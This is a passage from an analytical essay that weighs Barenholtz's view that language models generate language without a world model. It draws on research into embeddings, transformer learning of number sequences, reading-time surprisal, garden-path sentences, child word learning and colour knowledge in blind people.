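Barenholtz repeated the exercise on two claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a "pain axis" in 25 LLMs, a direction in their internal numbers that separates sentences about pain from matched controls such as "The footsteps behind me get closer. I feel:". Static embeddings reached an AUC of 0.85 to 0.88 on held-out sentences, and the LLMs 0.91 to 1.00. AUC is the chance that a random pain sentence scores higher than a random control, so guessing gives 0.5. The static embeddings were much worse at telling pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), a distinction the LLMs made in every case.

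Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) found directions for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5, using stories written under instructions not to name the emotion. They didn't release the stories, so Barenholtz used 709 that somebody else had generated from the same instructions. Using static embeddings, he identified the right emotion out of twelve for 41 to 51% of stories on new topics, compared with 8% for guessing. Stories that never use the word "grief" evidently still contain most of the words that people use around grief.

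### A floor and what lies above it

These results support the view that success with a probe doesn't by itself show that a network has a world model. In the paper, Barenholtz claims only this, and says he isn't claiming that LLMs "necessarily lack internal models of the world". This is much more careful than his claim to Levin that language doesn't need a world model.

Results from static embeddings are a minimum, and an LLM may do much more. The largest model Barenholtz probed, Llama-2-7B, dates from 2023 and is far smaller than the models of late 2026. He also leaves out evidence from interventions. For example, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on moves in the board game Othello, found the board position in its internal numbers, and changed it. The network's next moves then changed to suit the new position. Static embeddings can't be used to reproduce or explain away an experiment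 like this, because it tests what the network does with the information.

The floor is surprisingly high, but this doesn't obviously help Barenholtz. Someone who thinks words get their meaning from reference would also expect it, since people who live near one another write about the same rivers, governments and diseases. Theories of why embeddings are so orderly don't obviously help him either. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Karkada and colleagues (2025) derive regularities such as king − man + woman ≈ queen from co-occurrence counts, but they start by assuming that words have attributes, such as being royal or feminine, that affect which words appear nearby. A probe on an embedding can't show whether those attributes belong to the words alone or to actual kings and queens.

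### Fibonacci numbers and the jello argument

Barenholtz also cites what transformers can't learn. In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, he described trying them on Fibonacci sequences, where each number is the sum of the previous two, and Tribonacci sequences, where it is the sum of the previous three. "They suck at doing it," he said. He attributed the failure to the data, which he said lack the structure of language because an external rule produces the numbers. He called this "pretty strong evidence" that LLMs merely use structure already in language. He appears not to have published the design or the results, so it is unclear how he represented the numbers as tokens or what he counted as failure.

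Fibonacci numbers grow fast. The fiftieth is 12,586,269,025, so a model might learn the rule and still fail at long addition. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, avoided this problem by keeping only the remainder after division by 127. In their version, 34, 55 and 89 are followed by 17, because 55 + 89 = 144 and 144 − 127 = 17. They also made sure that no two neighbouring numbers in a test sequence had been neighbours in training, so a model couldn't have memorised the answer.

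Small transformers learned the rule. In one experiment, a four-layer model learned it together with a second rule and predicted over 98% of the numbers in new sequences, even with a tenth of the input hidden. It succeeded only when Chen and colleagues trained it in stages, and failed when they trained it on everything at once. This suggests that a failure in one set-up is weak evidence about what transformers can learn.

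The Tribonacci case is less clear-cut. Subtracting the rule for one number from the rule for the next gives a shortcut:

$$q_t-q_{t-1}=q_{t-1}-q_{t-4}\quad\text{so}\quad q_t=2q_{t-1}-q_{t-4}$$

The shortcut calculates each number from two earlier numbers instead of the three the original rule uses, but it can't start before the fifth number. The transformers readily learned the shortcut and struggled with the fourth number, where only the original rule works. When Chen and colleagues weighted errors on the fourth number forty times as heavily, the models appeared to learn the original rule. The models failed to learn most of the four-term rules that had no such shortcut.

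Earlier evidence supported both sides. The simplest of these tasks is adding two numbers and keeping the remainder, and Nanda and colleagues (2023), among others, found that transformers trained on it develop structured methods of calculation. *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025) reports that one layer with a single attention head, the component that draws on earlier tokens, is enough to learn the easier of two pseudo-random number tasks. On Barenholtz's side, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) reports that small transformers took shortcuts on tasks with a recursive rule and didn't fully learn it.

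Breccia, Gerace and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees*, tried a much harder rule. They turned each whole number into a tree that shows the pattern of its prime factors without identifying the primes, so 6, 10, 14 and 15, each the product of two different primes, get the same tree. They trained a model with the same design as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 LLM, on the trees for numbers up to 100 billion. It predicted about 40% of the next trees correctly, compared with just under 10% for a simpler statistical model, and did equally well on numbers around a quadrillion, far beyond its training range.

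The model also gave low probability to runs of four or more consecutive numbers with no repeated prime factor. Such runs are impossible because one of any four consecutive numbers is divisible by 4, which is 2 × 2. Breccia and colleagues claim only that the model has picked up the statistical pattern this fact produces, not that it represents the fact itself. Barenholtz could similarly claim only that LLMs have picked up the statistical patterns geography produces in text.

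But the results leave him with a problem about what counts as an external rule. The Fibonacci remainders are autogenerative by his own definition, since any two neighbours determine the next number. If this counts as structure in the data, Fibonacci sequences don't contrast with language in the way he needs. If it doesn't count, transformers can learn something besides distributional structure, and they may have done so with language too. He could argue instead that the difference is one of degree, because language has many overlapping clues and a bare rule provides only one. That is plausible, but it wouldn't show that the models contribute nothing of their own.

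### Translating between models

If the structure lies in language, different models trained on different texts should arrive at much the same structure. Replying to a reader of his newsletter, Barenholtz mentioned an article about translating between embedding systems as "potentially strong support". He didn't name it, but the description fits *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

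Jha and colleagues worked with models that turn a whole passage into one embedding. Two such models usually produce incompatible embeddings, like two maps with unrelated grids. They trained a translator on one model's embeddings of a million short passages and the other model's embeddings of a million different ones, so it never saw the same passage in both formats. Training favored output that resembled the target model's real embeddings, returned to the original embedding when translated back, and preserved how similar passages were to one another.

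For one pair of models, the two embeddings of the same passage had an average cosine similarity of −0.03 before translation and 0.80 after it. The translated embedding was closest to the correct passage, out of 8,192, in 99% of cases. The lowest figure across all twenty pairings was 82%. Results varied much more on hospital records, which are unlike the training passages. Some pairings scored 100%, several scored below 15%, and one scored 1%. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts.

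The experiment is good evidence that the models share a pattern of relations distinctive enough to be matched across models without a dictionary. It supports Barenholtz against the view that each network develops its own private scheme. But all the models are transformers trained on human writing, so the experiment can't show how much of the pattern comes from language and how much from their shared design.

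The result is not evidence for or against reference. The translator matches one set of numbers derived from text to another, and it could do so whether or not either set refers to things in the world, such as rivers and hospitals. Jha and colleagues started from a conjecture that large enough vision models converge on the same representation. The obvious reason they would converge is that they receive pictures of the same world. Perhaps someone could align a text model with a vision model in the same way. That would match words to appearances, but the link to the world would come from the vision model.

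### Why airplanes have wings

Some knowledge seems harder to get from word associations. People accept both "airplanes have wings" and "airplanes have passengers", but they think having wings is part of being an airplane and having passengers isn't. The two sentences have the same grammar, and some psychologists have argued that nobody could learn the difference by association. Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2024), in *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction*, tested whether language models had learned it.

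Hu and colleagues first asked 84 people to rate 208 such statements from −3 (completely false) to +3 (completely true). Adding "because they are airplanes" lowered the average rating of "airplanes have wings" only from 2.9 to 2.6, but lowered that of "airplanes have passengers" from 1.8 to 0.6. The difference remained after they allowed for prevalence, or how common the property is among airplanes.

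Hu and colleagues tested six older models, from BERT to GPT-2, by measuring how close the embedding of a thing, such as an airplane, was to the embedding of a property, such as wings. Wings were closer to airplanes than passengers were, but the difference largely disappeared once the researchers controlled for prevalence. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for ratings directly, as they had asked people. The distinction barely appeared in GPT-3.5's ratings but was clear in GPT-4's.

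| Model | Correlation with people's judgements, item by item |
|---|---|
| BERT to GPT-2 (2018–2019) | 0.21 to 0.28 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 0.61 |

Hu and colleagues take GPT-4's success as proof that a learner could in principle get the distinction from language alone, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. They switched from measuring distances to asking questions at the point where the results improved, so the new method may account for some of the improvement. They also list GPT-4's training sources as unknown, and its developers had tuned it to answer questions. Even the newest model they tested is more than three years old, so the early failures are weak evidence about current LLMs.

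If the result holds up, it helps Barenholtz in one way, because text would then contain a distinction that psychologists had thought could never be learned by association. It also makes simple association a less convincing explanation of how the larger models use the text, since the smaller models' embeddings mostly reflected how common a property was.

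## Whether human speakers use language this way

Barenholtz thinks that if LLMs produce text from word relations alone, people probably do too. He told a reader of his newsletter that if next-token generation "solves language", it seems "unreasonable" to suppose humans have a completely different mechanism. He has said that human language "is also an LLM", but also that the brain isn't "literally an LLM". In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, he called the inference from LLMs to people "the obvious conclusion" and, a moment later, "a very controversial statement".

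The success of LLMs can't settle whether people use language the same way, because two systems can do the same job by different means. Barenholtz therefore lists evidence about people. They produce and understand speech word by word, and unpredictable words take them more effort. They stumble over certain sentences as a sequential process would, and their brain activity resembles the embeddings in LLMs. He hasn't decided what a token would be for a human speaker, though he suspects the details don't matter much.

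### One word at a time

Barenholtz writes in the iai essay that "we begin sentences without knowing how they will end." That is often true, but slips of the tongue such as "writing a mother to my letter" suggest that speakers can choose a word well before they say it. He told a newsletter reader that next-token generation can also take the future into account, because the words so far already point in some direction. This is a fair reply, but it makes word-by-word speech weak evidence for his view, since people can only say one word at a time, whatever process chooses the words.

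The evidence on effort is much better. Psychologists measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal:

$$s(w_t)=-\log_2 p(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

A word's surprisal rises by 1 bit each time its probability halves, so a word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has 10 bits. Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, combined six sets of English reading data, with over 2.2 million data points in total. They took word probabilities from five language models, ranging from a table of word counts to GPT-3. Reading time rose roughly in a straight line with surprisal, so halving a word's probability added about the same amount of reading time whether the word was likely or very unlikely. This counts against the idea that readers merely get a head start on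 words they have guessed, because differences among very unlikely words would then hardly affect reading time.

Barenholtz would expect this result, but so would people who think readers work out an interpretation. Roger Levy, one of Shain's co-authors, showed in 2008 that a word's surprisal equals how much it changes a reader's beliefs about the structure of the sentence. Suppose a reader is considering four equally likely analyses, and the next word fits only one of them. The word had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The reader's confidence in the remaining analysis rises from 1/4 to 1, and the logarithm of that fourfold increase is also 2 bits. Reading times therefore can't show whether a reader infers what the sentence means or only tracks which words follow which.

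The smallest version of GPT-2 also matched human readers better than GPT-3, which has over 1,000 times as many parameters and predicts text more accurately. This is a little odd if people continue text much as LLMs do, since the more accurate model should then match them better. But GPT-3 was trained on far more text than any person reads, so it may predict words too accurately to match human readers.

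### Garden paths and long distances

Most readers of "When the girl attacked the lamb remained relatively calm" first think the girl attacked the lamb, then slow down sharply at "remained". Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because it leads the reader the wrong way. Such sentences are good evidence that people commit to an interpretation before the sentence ends, but word probabilities from ordinary language models don't explain how much difficulty they cause.

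*Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) calculates the delay that GPT-2 predicts for one type of garden-path sentence. Reading time rises by about 2 milliseconds for each bit of GPT-2 surprisal, and the word that exposes the reader's mistake carries about 4 bits more than it does in a clear version of the sentence, so the predicted delay is about 8 milliseconds. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (Yoshida, Isono and colleagues, 2026) reviews work in which language models predict only a tenth to a thirtieth of the real delay across several types of garden path.

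Readers may need extra time on garden path sentences because they have to rebuild the sentence's structure. *Syntactic Belief Update as the Driver of Garden Path Processing Difficulty* (2026) argues that changes in readers' beliefs about syntax, apart from the particular words, best explain the difficulty. This explanation would be awkward for Barenholtz, who lists syntax among the mechanisms that language does not need.

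Or perhaps people's expectations just differ from GPT-2's. Yoshida and colleagues tested this by training three sizes of GPT-2 further so that their surprisals better predicted how long people spent on each word of some garden-path sentences. The reading times came from 220 to 440 native English speakers per sentence. The adjusted models then captured the delays in sentences with different verbs, and training on one type of garden path carried over to others. The models also became better at predicting how people read ordinary text.

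So a system that only predicts the next word can also predict where readers slow down, which is encouraging for Barenholtz. But researchers had to tune the models on human reading times to do this, because the original training text had not been enough. Yoshida and colleagues also ask what could count against a theory based on surprisal if researchers can tune a model to fit the delays.

Barenholtz's other example is agreement attraction, the error in "the key to the cabinets are missing", where the verb agrees with the wrong noun. He says such effects grow with distance. *Dependency Resolution Difficulty Increases with Distance in Persian Separable Complex Predicates* (2016) reports a related effect. Many Persian verbs have two parts that can be separated, so a reader has to keep the first part in mind until the second arrives. In one experiment, readers were slower when the parts were further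 apart, whether the second part was easy or hard to predict. Predictability itself had only a weak effect.

This looks like a memory limit, and Yoshida and colleagues' adjusted models also failed to account for difficulties that probably come from memory. Barenholtz can accommodate it, since he describes a speaker as choosing the next unit "under attention and memory limits". But a speaker who kept track of things in the world would have those limits too.

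### Brain activity

Contreras Kallens and Christiansen (2024), in *Distributional Semantics*, review studies that link word statistics to brain scans. In an early one, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) counted how often concrete nouns occurred near a set of verbs. They trained a program to predict a person's brain activity for a noun from those counts, then tested it on nouns it hadn't been trained on. It was right 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Later studies found that embeddings from LLMs do better, partly because they take context into account.

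Mitchell and colleagues deliberately chose verbs for basic sensing and moving. A noun's pattern of brain activity may therefore have been predictable because people use their senses and muscles to deal with the thing it names, and mention this when they write about it. Someone who believes in grounding would expect the same 75%. The better results with LLMs don't show that the brain predicts the next word, either. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen cite Antonello and Huth (2023), who explain the match without assuming that the brain and the models share prediction as a principle. A model may learn features of language that are useful for many purposes, and the brain may respond to those features for different reasons.

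### How much a child hears

Children learn to talk from far less language than LLMs do. A child in a talkative household might hear 10 million words a year. At that rate, it would take 200,000 years to hear as many words as there were tokens in Llama-2's training text, about 2 trillion.

Barenholtz thinks children, too, learn by next-token prediction. They hear words in sequence, expect what comes next, and find out whether they were right. One of his readers, who has spent a lot of time learning languages, objected that a learner tries to work out what the other person means, using the situation and everything else available.

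Another reader pointed out that LLMs learn from far more data than children do. Barenholtz replied that developers use the crude method of feeding as much text as possible to the largest possible model, whereas children get a richer curriculum, with sights and sounds in a suitable "behavioral" setting. He expects that something similar would greatly reduce the amount of data LLMs need. He also said that how a system reaches its final state may not matter.

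The first reply may well be right, but it is a large concession. If sights, sounds and actions let a child learn from so few words, then contact with the world matters to human language, at least while a person is acquiring it. The second reply is partly fair, since two students can learn the same theorem from different books. But it depends on children and LLMs ending up in the same state, which Barenholtz has to show.

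A modest amount of speech seems to contain some of what children know about language. Redington, Chater and Finch (1993) took 2.1 million words that adults had said to children and recorded which common words occurred within two places of each other. Grouping words with similar neighbours was enough to recover categories much like nouns and verbs. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen report mixed evidence on whether neural language models learn words in the order children do.

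A harder test is what children expect of words they have never heard. Toddlers learn that balls are round, and also that things with the same name usually have the same shape. Psychologists call the second generalisation an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. It lets a child who sees one new object and hears its name look for others of that shape.

Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small autoregressive models on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing". Here "mundi" stands for a shape that every blicket has, while colours and textures vary. The sentences followed this pattern for 32 kinds of object. Across 120 training runs, the models always preferred the right shape for nouns they had trained on. They chose correctly between two shapes for new nouns only 50 to 52% of the time, no better than guessing.

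This result is less damning than it sounds, because the models had seen no example of the new noun and had no basis for choosing between the two shapes. A child who knew that names go with shapes would also have had to guess.

Cacioli also ran a fairer test, giving the model one example of a new object before asking about its shape. The correct shape rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28 among the model's guesses. But when he asked about a different new noun after the same example, the average rank was nearly the same, 4.33. The example had apparently made the model more likely to repeat the shape it contained, whatever the noun.

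This is evidence, though not strong, against overhypotheses in these models. Their embeddings for the new nouns were untrained and nearly identical, so the models could hardly tell the nouns apart. The sentences were also so repetitive that a model could do well by learning the template. Today's large language models can use a made-up word after a single definition, but they have read vastly more than a toddler has heard. We don't yet know whether a model could learn to do this from language alone, given only as much as a child hears.

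### Colour words without colour

People blind from birth offer a more direct test of what can be learned from language without the relevant sense. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 such adults and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, such as a fairy-tale book and an instruction manual.

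The researchers compared each person's answers with the average answers of 40 of the sighted participants. The correlation averaged 0.72 for the other sighted people and 0.59 for the blind participants, where 1 means the same ranking of the objects. A text-only version of GPT-4 reached about 0.5 with each group. People can evidently learn a good deal about how things look without seeing them, and much of that knowledge must come from language, since nobody can hear or touch a colour.

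Hauptman and colleagues conclude that people infer an object's appearance from what its maker wanted. They don't think the blind participants were just drawing on associations between words. Asked about the fairy-tale book, one blind participant explained that "colors grab a kid's attention". The blind participants' estimates also correlated at 0.82 with other people's ratings of how much having many colours would help the object do its job.

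This is plausible, but GPT-4 gave more colours to the same kinds of object as people did, and by about as much. The differences within pairs in its answers correlated at 0.60 with those of the blind participants and at only 0.23 with those of the sighted. Barenholtz could say that blind people and GPT-4 both had to rely on language and ended up with similar answers. The explanations don't help much to decide the matter, because GPT-4 could cite experience it didn't have, as when it justified its answer about instruction manuals with "Most I've seen".

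Barenholtz can also draw on *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025), which used word embeddings to predict which adjectives people associate with colours, such as "hot" with red. The predictions worked for blind and sighted English speakers, and embeddings trained on fiction did better than GPT-4. The associations came mostly from indirect links, in which a colour and an adjective appear near similar words but don't often appear together.

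Blind people can learn only so much this way. In earlier work that Hauptman and colleagues cite, all the sighted participants called bananas yellow, but only half of the blind ones did. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* (2025) describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them. Brain studies suggest that blind and sighted people share a form of colour knowledge that comes from language, and that sighted people have a second form that comes from the senses, according to *Leveraging Context for Perceptual Prediction Using Word Embeddings* (2025). Blind people also don't seem to treat visual words as purely abstract. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) notes that their brains respond differently to "rainbow" than to "freedom", and differently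 again to "rain", which they can feel.

So someone who has never seen red can still use the word "red" correctly in most ordinary conversation. Barenholtz's view predicts this, but so does Harnad's, because someone who has learned other words through touch and hearing can learn colour words from descriptions. Blind people lack sight, but they have a body, several other senses and a lifetime among people who care about colour.

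### The archive and the people who wrote it

The linguist Roy Harris, whose work Bishop and Cowley draw on, held that people use signs to coordinate what they will do next. He rejected the idea that words are fixed labels that carry thoughts from one person to another.

Bishop and Cowley apply their distinction between language and its archive to the clay tablets. In their view, the algorithm finds a real property of the tablets, but the meaning of the symbols was part of what the vanished people were doing when they wrote them. Living speakers draw on the archive and keep changing it. Cowley tells students that language is a sea in which we are "unusual fish because we make up the sea".

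If that is right, the corpus has its structure because people with bodies and purposes wrote it. Contreras Kallens and Christiansen argue that each generation has to learn the language and get things done with it, so over time the language comes to reflect human minds and needs. They call the result "partially grounded by proxy". In their view, word statistics describe the public patterns that speakers share, but not the means by which each speaker uses them. This may also explain why GPT-3 models the corpus better than GPT-2 but is a worse guide to how people read.

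Nicaraguan Sign Language, which Phillip Hart mentions in a comment on Barenholtz's essay, is a clear example of the problem. Deaf children in Nicaragua began to create it after new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. They had gestures from home, but no shared sign language whose patterns they could continue. Something other than an existing corpus must have produced the language's structure, and a plausible source is what the children saw and wanted to tell each other.

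Barenholtz's best answer is that it doesn't matter where the structure of language came from. The structure is now in the language itself, and LLMs show that it is enough to generate more language. A child born today learns a language that already has this structure.

This answer protects the claim that a system can produce language without contact with the world, but it explains speakers much less well. The ability to generate a sensible continuation doesn't explain why somebody says one sensible thing and not another. Cowley's example is saying "boo" to a goose. When a goose blocks a walker's path, "boo" fits the situation, but so do "hello, goose" and keeping quiet. The walker says "boo" because the goose is there and they want it to move. Barenholtz would call the sight of the goose a prompt, and presumably the wish as well. But then the prompt explains most of what the walker says, and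 neither the goose nor the wish is in the archive.
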